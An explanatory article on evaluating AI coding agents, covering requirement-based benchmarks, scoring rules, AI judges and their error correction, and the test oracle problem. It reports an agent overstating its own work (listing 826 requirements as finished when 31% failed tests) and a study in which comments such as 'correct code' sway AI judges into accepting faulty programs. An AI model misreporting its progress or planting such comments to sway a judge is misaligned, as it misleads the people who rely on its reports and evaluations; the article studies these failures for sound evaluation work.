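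A requirement counts as met only if all its scenarios pass. In the main results, the best combination was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a tool called GPT-Engineer. It passed 69.4% of the scenarios and met 53.8% of the requirements.

Requirements drawn from finished code are certain to be achievable, but they leave out anything users wanted that the original developer overlooked.

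*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRDBench, which starts from the request instead. The team collected 50 Python projects from user requests, academic projects and theses. For each project, AI models wrote a product requirement document, which tells developers what to build, and then a program skeleton and a list of checks. People with undergraduate-level training ran the checks and sent faulty ones back for repair, which took about eight hours per project. The team then removed the skeleton so that the agents under test had to build everything themselves.

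PRDBench has 1,262 checks. Of these, 729 run the program from the command line with simulated user input, 409 are unit tests, and 124 compare the program's output files with reference files. An AI judge runs the checks and decides the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 45.5% in October 2025.

A list like this is only as good as its individual checks. In one PRDBench project, the program must find the best site for a logistics centre serving McDonald's restaurants in Anhui, a Chinese province. One check requires the site to lie between 115 and 120 degrees longitude and 30 and 35 degrees latitude. That area is roughly 470 by 550 kilometres and covers most of the province, so a program could miss the right site by a hundred kilometres and still pass the check.

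DevAI, an earlier benchmark, has 55 AI development tasks with 365 human-written requirements, and records which requirements depend on others. Fu and colleagues credit it as the first to use an AI agent to judge coding agents, but object that it mostly checks whether programs run and produce output in the right format. Claude Code scored 73.0% when they ran it on DevAI.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced RAL-Bench in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*. They took 38 Python projects from GitHub, wrote a short request for each, and built system tests, which run the finished program as a whole. They kept only the tests that the original project passes. A typical project has about 11 tests of function and a few of quality. To check whether the tests could detect faults, they planted two defects in each project, and the functional tests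 caught all 76. That's encouraging, although a model can go wrong in far more than two ways on each project.

RAL-Bench also shows how much a score can depend on whether the model is told the module and package names that the tests expect. For one project, a tool that hides messages in images, GPT-5.2 passed 17% of the functional tests when it had only the request and 67% when it also had a list of those names. All models receive this list in the main results.

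| Benchmark | Tasks | What it checks | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI | 55 | 365 requirements, with dependencies | Claude Code: 73.0% (October 2025) |
| E2EDev | 46 | 244 requirements through 703 scenarios | Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-Engineer: 53.8% of requirements (2025) |
| PRDBench | 50 | 1,262 unit tests, commands and file comparisons | Claude Code: 45.5% (October 2025) |
| RAL-Bench | 38 | About 11 functional tests per project, plus quality | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 43.9% of functional tests (February 2026) |

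Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table, so these scores are weak evidence of what agents can build in December 2026. The scores also don't show which benchmarks are harder, because the test conditions differ. In RAL-Bench, for example, the model must write the whole program in one attempt and can't run or repair its code, while Claude Code works in many steps.

The wording of a request also affects the score. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on two other versions of each request, and its functional score rose from 41.8% to 49.7% when the request was clarified and to 49.2% when it was only paraphrased. They call these differences small, but eight points is more than the gap between the first and fifth models in their ranking, and both scores are above 45%, which no model exceeded in the main results.

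### Four ways to combine the results

Suppose an agent builds a booking page for a clinic, and the page looks right but its form never saves anything. The evaluator has weighted each requirement by its importance to the clinic.

| Requirement | Depends on | Weight | Own check | Met, counting dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only valid slots on offer | – | 2 | Pass | Yes |
| 2. No double bookings | 3 | 4 | Pass | No |
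| 3. Booking and confirmation | 1 | 3 | Fail | No |
| 4. Receptionist's list | 3 | 2 | Fail | No |
| 5. Page loads within two seconds | 1 | 1 | Pass | Yes |

Requirement 2 passes even though nobody can book on the page. Its check sends two booking attempts for the same slot and confirms only that no more than one booking exists afterwards, so having no bookings counts as a pass.

The requirement satisfaction rate is the share of requirements whose own check passes, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. It is easy to understand, but it gives a slow page the same weight as a double booking. When a benchmark has several projects, its publisher has to say how it averages them. If one program meets both of its requirements and another meets none of its 11, the rate is 15% with all requirements pooled and 50% averaged over projects.

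A weighted score divides the weight of the passed requirements by the total weight. The booking page gets 7 out of 12, or 58%. Weights let the score reflect the client's priorities, but someone has to choose them, and a client who hasn't thought about them may not know what to choose. Some weights come from the scoring method itself. E2EDev reports a "balanced score", and its published figures fit a mixture of 60% requirement satisfaction and 40% scenario pass rate. The scenario pass rate gives more weight to requirements that have more scenarios.

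A dependency-aware score counts a requirement only if its own check passes and the program also meets everything it depends on. Requirement 2's unearned pass no longer counts, which leaves 2 out of 5, or 40%. The drawback is that one fault can lower the score by several points. If a developer could repair the form by changing one line, 40% makes the page look much less finished than it is. Even so, 40% overstates how useful the page is to the clinic, which can't take any bookings.

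The full-completion rate is the share of tasks in which the program meets every requirement, so this page adds nothing to it. The same program can therefore score 60%, 58%, 40% or 0%, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which rule produced it.

### Why few programs meet every requirement

If a program has ten requirements and meets each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the probability that it meets them all is

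0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If a program has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it has a 36% chance of meeting all 20. To have a 90% chance of meeting all the requirements when there are ten, it would need to meet each one about 99% of the time.

Real failures are seldom independent, because one fault can break several requirements and some projects are harder than others. If each of the ten requirements is still met 95% of the time, 95% of programs are complete when the failures all fall on the same programs, but only half are complete when no program has more than one failure. The requirement satisfaction rate is 95% in both cases, so it does not determine the full-completion rate.

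The E2EDev results show this clustering. Each requirement has about 2.9 scenarios on average. If scenarios failed independently, the 69.4% scenario pass rate would mean that roughly 35% of requirements passed all of their scenarios, but 53.8% did.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) is the clearest recent example of a large gap between partial and complete success. It describes 101 programming assignments, each in a different existing project, in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handoff, must collect the requirements from colleagues and company records, and then writes code that is scored by hidden tests. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files on average, and an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

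Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the fail-to-pass tests and completed 7 of the 101 assignments. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% and completed 8. The next model, Seed Evolving, passed 39.1% and completed one.

Not knowing the requirements seems to explain only some of the agents' failures. When Xuan gave two of the models the complete requirements at the start, their test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, which took GPT-6 Astra to nearly 79%, but neither model completed any more assignments. Cornelißen reports that in detailed records for Opus 5.5, 56% of the failed tests that could be traced to a requirement concerned one the agent already knew about. Opus also reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests, so an agent's own list of completed work is a poor substitute for checking it.

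Faulty tests could also contribute. If a project has 25 checks and each wrongly rejects a correct program 1% of the time, a perfect program would pass them all only 78% of the time. A single test that demands an unstated detail can make an assignment impossible to complete while barely changing the average pass rate. A few very difficult requirements in most assignments or a few bad tests could explain the unchanged completion counts in SWE-CoWork, and the totals don't show which.

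Stripe, the payments company, found a similar pattern when it tested coding agents on payment integrations. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*).

Complete success isn't always this rare. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated workdays of office tasks, which don't involve building software. A day counts only if the agent fulfils every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the other 16 models stayed below 20%. A strict rule can therefore produce widely different scores once some models are good enough to meet it.

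Which rate to use depends on who will finish the work. A development team that plans to complete the program itself can learn a lot from the share of requirements met, especially with a list of the failures. The clinic's manager has no developers, so she needs to know how often an agent delivers a page she can use as is.

### Measuring security, speed and maintainability

Users rarely state quality requirements, and a tester often can't judge them with a yes or no. Speed is the easiest to define precisely. For requirement 5, a tester could choose a particular phone and connection, load the page 100 times, and require at least 95 loads to finish within two seconds. The page then clearly passes or fails, but only because somebody chose the limit.

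When nobody has set a limit, evaluators can compare the program with a reference. Pan and colleagues do this for most of the five qualities in RAL-Bench. In the formulas, "new" is the generated program and "ref" the original project.

| Quality | Measurement | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | An index of how simple the code's structure is | r / (1 + r), where r = new / ref | 0.36 |
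| Security | High-risk warnings from a program that scans the code | (ref + 1) / (new + 1), at most 1 | 0.24 |
| Robustness | Tests with invalid, extreme or unexpected input | Share of tests passed | 0.16 |
| Efficiency | Running time on a fixed set of tests | ref / new, at most 1 | 0.12 |
| Resource use | Memory and processor load | Average of ref / new for each, at most 1 | 0.12 |

If the original takes two seconds and the generated program takes five, the efficiency score is 0.4. If the scanner finds one high-risk problem in the original and three in the generated program, the security score is 2/4, or 0.5. Efficiency and resource use are each measured while tests run, and each scores zero if the program fails those tests.

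Under the maintainability formula, a program exactly as maintainable as the original has r = 1 and scores only 0.5. A program that equals the original in all five qualities therefore gets a total of 0.82, not 1, so the study's highest total, 58.1% for GPT-4 Turbo, is closer to the original's standard than it looks.

A more serious weakness of the security score is that its formula would give an empty program full marks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest kind of model in the comparison, tied for the highest security score at 97.4%, although it passed only 29.8% of the functional tests. Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed the most functional tests but scored 76.8% on security. One likely reason is that a scanner has few problems to find in a program that does little. Pan and colleagues describe the measure as a signal of risk that can miss problems specific to an application.

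The clinic's open list of bookings is an example of such a problem. A scanner may find nothing wrong in the code that displays the list, because the fault is a missing rule about who can see it. A scenario can check this directly: given that nobody has logged in, when someone opens the address of the daily list, then the page shows no names.

Maintainability matters mainly to the people who will change the program later. An index of code structure captures only part of it and doesn't measure, for instance, whether the names make sense. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) instead tracks how the code's structure erodes and how wordy the code becomes as agents extend software over many rounds.

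Counting quality can change which model looks best. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first of 16 models on function in RAL-Bench but twelfth on the combined quality score. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed almost the same share of functional tests, about 27.5%, yet scored 57.6% and 35.2% on quality. The ranking stayed nearly the same when all five weights were equal, but it changed much more when Pan and colleagues combined the models' ranks instead of their scores.

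Newer models also score lower under a stricter standard. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks in existing projects and covers, among other things, whether new code follows the project's conventions. It reports a "basic" and a "tasteful" solve rate. Opus 5.5 leads with 61.8% basic and 39.3% tasteful, while GPT-6 Astra scores 60% and 36.8%.

Averaging scores across qualities lets a good score on one make up for a bad score on another. In RAL-Bench, a program with a security score of zero could still get 0.76 if it did perfectly on everything else. Some faults should rule a program out however well it does otherwise, as a single prohibited action does in ORGWorld. The clinic's manager would not accept a page that shows strangers the reasons for patients' visits, however quickly it loads, so an evaluator working for her would make privacy a condition of acceptance and apply the weights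 only to pages that meet it.

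## Can an AI judge decide whether a requirement is met?

When a web page lacks the fixed labels and addresses that a test needs, or a requirement is hard to turn into a test, evaluators often use an AI judge. This is a language model that receives the requirement and some evidence about the program and returns a verdict. Research on such judges has grown quickly. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found one study of them in software engineering from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025 up to August. To check a requirement, a judge usually gives a yes or no verdict on one program without a reference solution, though judges can also compare two programs or rank several.

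### What the judge can observe

The clinic's third requirement is that a patient who fills in the booking form receives a confirmation email with the date and time. Suppose the agent's page has two faults. On a phone, a cookie banner covers the "Book" button, so tapping it does nothing. On a computer, the booking goes through, but the email gives the time an hour late because the server is set to another time zone.

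The simplest kind of judge only reads the code. If it finds a function that saves the booking and a line that emails the booked date and time, it may well conclude that the requirement is met. It can learn little from the source files about how the page looks on a small screen or how the server is configured. But reading the code can reveal cases nobody would think to try, such as a line that skips the email if the patient's reason is longer than 500 characters.

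Agent-as-a-Judge, the method introduced with DevAI, lets the judge collect its own evidence by inspecting project files and, in many versions, running commands. The judge could start the program, submit a booking from the command line and open the resulting message in a stand-in email service. This would expose the wrong hour but not the covered button, because the command bypasses the page.

Interaction-as-a-Judge uses a computer-use agent, a model that looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. On a phone-sized screen, the agent would choose a slot, fill in the form, press the button and find that nothing happened. On a larger screen, it would see "Confirmation sent" and probably accept the page, unless it had access to the mailbox and could check whether the email arrived.

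Each judge can therefore miss a fault that another would find, and evaluators can combine judges. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave their judge both the source code and a record of its own session with the program. They tested it on 67 games that users had built by instructing an AI agent. When a user complained, for example that the player fell through the platforms, the researchers recorded the matching requirement (the player can stand on platforms) as broken in that version of the game. If the user later confirmed a fix or stopped complaining, they recorded it as working. A language model drafted these labels and a person checked them, resulting in 323 broken and 89 working requirements.

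An agent recognised 63.0% of the broken requirements when it could inspect the code but not play the game, and 71.1% when it could play. It recognised 91.0% of the working requirements without play and 92.1% with it, so playing helped mainly with finding faults. Chi and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 77.0% without play and 81.6% with it, which matches the simple average of the rates for broken and working requirements. If all 412 requirements counted equally, accuracy would be about 69% and 76%, because most of them were broken.

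Even the better judge failed to recognise 29% of the faults that users had complained about, though it could also answer "unverifiable" and so may not have accepted all of them. Stronger models recognised a larger share of broken requirements, rising from 65.2% with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model tested, to 71.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Operating the program only helps if the agent is good at it. Chi and colleagues cite WebDevJudge, an earlier benchmark in which an agent that clicked through websites did worse than the best judges that couldn't, because it made mistakes in planning and carrying out its checks. In their own study, interaction also helped with repairs. An agent that used the game to check its own work repaired 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% for one that only checked the code, according to a stronger model that judged the repairs.

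### Checking the judge against people

Researchers test how far an AI judge can be trusted by giving the same cases to people and comparing the verdicts. For example, a person and a judge might both assess the same 100 requirements.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: met** | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| **Person: not met** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of cases in which both give the same verdict, here 57 + 28 out of 100, or 85%. Some of this would happen by luck. A judge that said "met" 69% of the time without looking at the program would agree with the person in 0.60 × 0.69 + 0.40 × 0.31 of the cases, or 53.8%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the judge covers:

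κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538) ≈ 0.68.

A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that always answered "met" would agree with this person 60% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

Real judges can come close to the one in the table. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 32 web applications, each of which a coding agent extends through ten successive requests. After each request, a computer-use agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries out short tests in a browser and grades each one yes, partial or no. Each model evaluated requires about 1,600 tests, which is why few teams have people do this work. Engineers graded 300 test runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their grades matched the judge's exactly on 87% of the 100 runs that tested a newly requested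 feature (kappa 0.69) and on 87.7% of all 300 runs (kappa 0.72).

The engineers mostly worked from the screenshots and actions that the judge had recorded. In the 261 cases where these were enough, they agreed with the judge 95% of the time. In the other 39, they had to open the application themselves, and agreement fell to 38.5%. Lower agreement is unsurprising in these cases because they were the doubtful ones, but the engineers might have found more disagreements among the other 261 if they had opened the application every time.

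The judge was also better at recognising success than failure. If "partial" counts as not met, it passed 204 of the 212 runs that the engineers passed, but also 17 of the 88 that they did not, or about one in five. This is hard to see from the agreement figure because most of the runs were successful.

*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI judge with several people. In its benchmark, E2EDevBench (not the E2EDev described earlier), agents write a whole Python package from only a requirements document. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the code, the document and some test results, and marks each requirement as implemented or not. It does this three times, and a requirement counts as implemented only if the judge marks it as implemented every time.

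Three computer science graduate students assessed 546 requirements from ten of the resulting projects. The judge agreed with individual students on 76% to 84% of them, and the students agreed with each other on 78% to 88%. The judge therefore agreed with the students only slightly less often than they agreed with each other. If about half of the requirements were met, as in the study's best results, chance agreement would be near 50%, and 80% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.6.

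The students' disagreements limit what any such comparison can show. When two careful people differ on one requirement in six, a judge cannot agree with both, so some of its apparent errors may be cases where the person was wrong or the requirement was vague. Three students can also all overlook the same fault, so agreement with them does not prove that a verdict is right.

Zeng and colleagues also found that agents' own tests, like their lists of completed work, are a poor guide. The finished programs passed 93.14% of the tests the agents wrote during development, but only 59.66% of the tests that another agent adapted from the original package. This second agent could not change the programs.

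An agent that overlooks a requirement won't write a test for it, and one that misreads a requirement will probably put the same mistake in the test. Of the unmet requirements, 32.4% were missing from the code altogether. The agents were told to keep debugging until their own tests passed, which raises the pass rate on those tests. The gap may overstate the problem somewhat, because the second agent could have adapted some tests badly and the original tests may check details that the document leaves out.

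Checking a judge against people is expensive, and IBM has tried to do without them. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes REFINE, which produces three versions of the same output in descending quality. For programs in COBOL, an old language that many large companies still use, a model plants two errors in a good program to make the second version, then changes half of the names in that version to make the third. The candidate judge scores each version from 1 to 7 and gets credit for every pair it puts in the right order. Ties count as wrong, so a judge that gives 6, 6 and 3 gets two of the three pairs right.

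Fandina and colleagues compared 12 combinations of model and instructions in this way. DeepSeek Coder, a model specialised in programming, did surprisingly badly at judging translations from COBOL to Java, which suggests that skill at writing code is a poor guide to skill at judging it. IBM used the method to find better judges, raising the share of correctly ordered pairs from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some tasks.

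However, REFINE can't replace human checks. Other AI judges decide which sets of three are clear enough to keep, and they removed 67 of the 241 translations, so a fault that no model detects is unlikely to affect the result. A judge can also rank three broken programs in the right order and still pass all of them.

### Judges that are too strict or too easily impressed

An AI judge that only reads code can reject many correct solutions. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected a correct and a faulty solution for each of more than 700 small programming tasks and asked five models whether the code met the description. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions to HumanEval problems and 35.9% of those in MBPP, a similar set of short Python exercises. When the instructions also asked it to explain a rejection and repair the code, those rates rose to 73.2% and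 87.9%.

The longer instructions did reduce false acceptances, which fell on MBPP from 19 to almost none, but false rejections there rose from 184 to 451. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed fault would do, but few development teams could work with a reviewer that rejects most correct code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, was less affected by the instructions but still rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP solutions with the short version and 62.3% with the long one. Some of these rejections may be fair, since the study relied on the benchmark to determine which solutions were correct, and short task descriptions can often be read in more than one way.

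Jin and Chen then sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In 14.1%, it relied on a requirement nobody had stated. An evaluator can therefore catch many false rejections by asking the judge for a failing input and running the program on it. Jin and Chen propose a related check, which runs both the original code and the judge's repaired version on tests. If the original passes, the rejection is doubtful.

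Comments in code can lead an AI judge to accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) took correct and incorrect programs from programming contests and changed only features that don't affect what a program does. Adding the comment "correct code" to incorrect Python programs raised the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 19.3% to 34.7%. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8% when added comments misdescribed the task. Replacing variable names with random letters also made some judges more lenient towards incorrect code. Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding did not remove these effects.

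All the judges in that study were models from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to sway. The problem still matters because coding agents usually comment their code, and those comments tend to describe what the code is supposed to do. Evaluators can remove comments automatically before a judge reads the code, and a judge that works only from the running page doesn't see them.

The two studies' results conflict on whether GPT-4o is too strict or too lenient. Jin and Chen found that with short instructions it accepted only 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval functions. Moon and colleagues found that it accepted 36.9% of the incorrect Python programs before they added misleading comments. The studies used different instructions, and real contest entries may contain subtler mistakes than the faults planted in short functions. Evaluators therefore have to measure a judge's error rates on the kind of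 software it will judge, with the instructions it will be given.

Several earlier studies reported that language models favour their own answers or those of related models. Nukrai and colleagues looked for this bias in EvoWeb by repeating the evaluation with judges from three other companies, and found no sign of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fifth of eight coding agents when it was the judge, and third under two of the other judges. Each new judge reversed the order of only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents. This is reassuring for judges that operate a web page, but judges that read code might still recognise and prefer a familiar style.

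Changing the judge affected the scores much more than the order. The average on EvoWeb's main scale, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.579 with the usual judge and 0.457 with Qwen3.5, the strictest of the four. Scores from different judges should not be compared, even on the same benchmark.

### Correcting a score for judge error

Evaluators can correct a judge's scores using two rates, both estimated from a sample of its verdicts that people have checked. Sensitivity is the share of met requirements that the judge passes, which is 57 out of 60, or 0.95, in the table of 100 requirements. Specificity is the share of unmet requirements that it fails, which is 28 out of 40, or 0.70.

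The judge's score combines correct passes with false acceptances. If the true rate is 60%, the judge passes 0.95 × 0.60 of all requirements correctly and 0.30 × 0.40 by mistake, which adds up to 0.69. Solving the same equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With an observed rate of 69%, the formula gives (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

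With these error rates, the raw score is too high for an agent that truly meets less than about 86% of its requirements and too low for one that meets more. A very good agent leaves few unmet requirements for the judge to accept by mistake and many met ones for it to reject by mistake, so an agent that meets 95% would score about 92%. The judge therefore makes agents look more alike than they are. The true difference between agents at 60% and 95% is 35 points, but the judge would report about 23.

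A corrected score is also less certain than it looks, because the two error rates are estimates. Suppose people measure those rates by checking 100 met and 100 unmet requirements, and the judge then assesses 1,000 others. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly eight points either side of the corrected 60%. The uncorrected score would be 69%, give or take three points, which looks more precise but excludes the true value.

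The correction assumes that the human verdicts are right and that the judge does better than chance (its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1). It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new programs as on the ones people checked. The last assumption is the most likely to fail when evaluators compare coding agents.

A second agent might also meet 60% of its requirements but write very confident comments that lower the judge's specificity on its code from 0.70 to 0.60. The judge would then pass 73% of the agent's requirements. Correcting that score with the first agent's error rates gives about 66%, so the second agent appears six points better when the two are equal. The correction widens the gap, which was four points in the raw scores.

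*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real models, though it used exam questions, not code. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how well a judge separates right from wrong answers. When one judge graded answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. On these questions, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the weaker one higher. Fiedler advises measuring the rates separately for each model before relying on shared ones, and being cautious whenever the denominator is small.

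This reduces the work a judge saves. If people have time for 200 verdicts, they could instead check 200 randomly chosen requirements without a judge. For an agent that meets 60% of its requirements, this gives an interval of about seven percentage points either way, slightly narrower than the interval for the corrected score in the example. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven judges that predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and human checking alone was more precise in every case. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge was more precise. A judge saves the most work when it is accurate, or when one set of human verdicts can safely be reused for many agents.

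The formula also applies only when a score is the simple share of requirements met, and some benchmarks combine verdicts differently. EvoWeb's main score, the Grade, assumes that users differ in how many faults they tolerate and stop making requests once a result falls below their limit. It multiplies each request's score by the lowest score on any earlier request, then averages the results. If an agent gets 0.5 on the first of ten requests and 1 on all the others, its Grade is 0.50. If the 0.5 comes on the last request, the Grade is 0.95. A judge's mistake can therefore lower an agent's Grade by almost half if it comes on the first request, but only slightly if it comes on the last. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 lead with Grades of 0.694 and 0.684, a gap that Nukrai and colleagues consider too small to rank them.

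The formula also doesn't show which 12 of the judge's 69 passes in the table are wrong. The clinic's manager would learn more from the evidence behind a verdict, such as the email that arrived and a recording of the booking, because she can check that evidence herself.

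## What can be measured when there is no reference answer?

The hidden tests and requirement lists described so far mostly come from something people already trust, such as a developer's fix or a finished program. The clinic's manager has no such reference, because if a page that did what she wanted already existed, she would not need a new one. She also has no test suite, and nobody has written down which slots her page should show for every possible calendar.

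Software engineers call this the test oracle problem, the difficulty of telling whether a program's output for a given input is right. Weyuker noted in 1982 that people write some programs "in order to determine the answer in the first place". For example, nobody knows the shortest route for a nurse with 60 home visits until a program has found it. The booking page is a milder case, because the manager could say whether any one screen is right but has no time to look at thousands.

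*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), the standard survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines ground truth as an oracle that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Some faults, such as a crash, are obvious without a reference. To find the others, evaluators can write tests from the requirements alone, infer requirements from the code and compare them with the originals, compare several programs written for the same request, or check whether several runs of one program satisfy rules that link them.

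### Writing tests before the code exists

An agent that sees only the requirements can't copy the code's mistakes into its tests, but it has to work out the correct results itself. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, measured how well agents do this. Their Req2Test-Bench, from October 2026, has 5,086 given/when/then scenarios. The developers of eight open-source projects wrote them, along with the test code that runs them.

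The benchmark hides that test code and the part of the program that implements the behaviour. An agent receives the scenario, the declarations of the main functions involved and the rest of the project, and writes its own test code. The evaluator then runs the new test on the complete program. A good test should pass, but a test whose functions are all empty also passes.

The evaluator therefore also plants small faults in the program, one at a time. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and a test "kills" a mutant by failing on it. On the clinic's page, one mutant might move the closing time from 17:00 to 18:00. A test that checks only the first slot of the day would still pass, but one that also checks the last slot would kill the mutant. A generated test counts as adequate if it passes on the original program and kills every mutant that the developers' own test kills. The developers' test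 kills about 121 mutants on average.

Qi and colleagues ran eight combinations of agent, model and settings on 2,051 of the scenarios. These are the five that used a high level of reasoning:

| Agent and model | Passing tests | Adequate tests | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Luna | 66.2% | 28.3% | $0.04 |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.5% | 34.4% | $0.16 |
| Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.8% | 33.8% | $0.24 |
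| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | 35.9% | $0.68 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Sol | 73.5% | 31.3% | $1.16 |

Codex with DeepSeek reached only 53.9% even when its tests had to kill only 95% of the mutants that the developers' tests killed, rather than every mutant. Of its inadequate tests, 77.9% ran at least one faulty line that the developers' test catches, but still passed.

Qi and colleagues then studied 200 inadequate tests from five of the combinations and traced 90% to 99% of them, depending on the combination, to something missing from the scenario. For example, 25 scenarios from the Algorand project list a few fields of a server's response, but the developers' tests compare the whole response. Only 9 of the 320 passing tests for these scenarios were adequate. When one of the researchers reworded 17 such scenarios to specify what else had to match, the number of adequate tests from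 GPT-6 Luna rose from 2 to 14.

This supports the diagnosis, but it also means that the developers' tests, like those in SWE-bench, check details that the task leaves out. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a test that checks only the fields named in the scenario may be a fair reading of it. The figures therefore probably understate how many tests check the requirement as written.

The clinic's manager also wouldn't know whether her page is right, so a failed test could be the fault of either the page or the test. Qi and colleagues' benchmark avoids this problem because the original program is known to be right, so any test that fails on it must be bad. Even the combination with the highest pass rate produced no passing test for 17% of the scenarios.

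A model's task is easier if it checks a result instead of predicting it. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) has a model derive varied inputs from the specification, runs the program on them, and asks the model whether each pair of input and output fits the specification. The model doesn't see the code at this stage, because earlier studies found that models reading code tend to accept whatever it does. The program counts as correct if enough pairs fit, and a threshold of 80% worked best overall.

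The tests used three mid-sized open models on programming-contest problems. The main measure was the correlation between verdict and truth, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. At the 80% threshold, the method scored 0.51 to 0.66 on the easier set of problems and 0.25 to 0.43 on the harder one. When the same models only read the code, they scored 0.46 to 0.61 and 0.19 to 0.33, respectively. The method is therefore an improvement, but verdicts with a correlation of 0.25 are still a poor basis for accepting a program.

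The method can also miss faults that cause crashes. If an input crashes the program, the method first tries to repair the input and then discards it, since the input itself may be invalid. One faulty program in the study was meant to turn a number x into a number y in as few steps as possible, but it crashed whenever x was larger than y. The method dropped every input that exposed the fault, and the program passed on the rest.

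### Working backwards from the code to the requirements

A developer who doesn't want to read the code can ask a model what the code does and compare the answer with the original request. Ponnusamy (2025), in *Bridging LLM-Generated Code and Requirements*, turns this idea, called reverse generation, into a score. A model writes code for a requirement. The same model then receives only the code and reconstructs the requirement from it. The SBC score compares the two texts:

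SBC = 0.7 × semantic similarity + 0.1 × BLEU + 0.2 × completeness.

For semantic similarity, a small language model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. BLEU, an old measure from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that the texts share. Completeness compares their keywords, which are mainly nouns and verbs:

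completeness = 1 − (missing keywords + extra keywords) / all distinct keywords.

Every distinct keyword is missing, extra or present in both texts, so completeness is simply the share of keywords that both texts contain.

One of Ponnusamy's requirements is for an API (a service that other programs can call) that calculates the area of a circle. The reconstructed requirement scored 0.78 for semantic similarity, 0.12 for BLEU and 0.30 for completeness, which gave it an SBC score of 0.62. The missing keywords included "api" and "create", and the extra ones included "endpoint" and "json". An endpoint is an address where programs can reach an API, so part of the penalty was for different wording.

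Ponnusamy applied the score to 90 requirements and four open models with 6.7 to 22 billion parameters. Ponnusamy judged from examples that reconstructions scoring above 0.55 were easy to interpret and those scoring above 0.65 were very close to the original in meaning. The study didn't compare the scores with people's judgments of the code or run the code, so it provides no evidence that programs with high scores work more often.

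It is easy to construct a case in which the score fails. Suppose an agent writes this function for the clinic:

```python
def free_slots(day, booked):
    """Free half-hour slots from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday."""
    if day.weekday() > 5:
        return []
    slots = [f"{h:02d}:{m:02d}" for h in range(9, 17) for m in (0, 30)]
    return [s for s in slots if s not in booked]
```

Python numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, so the third line excludes only Sunday. Patients can therefore book on Saturdays. A model asked to summarise the code could easily repeat the description in the function's second line. If the reconstruction has the same wording as the original requirement, the SBC score is a perfect 1.

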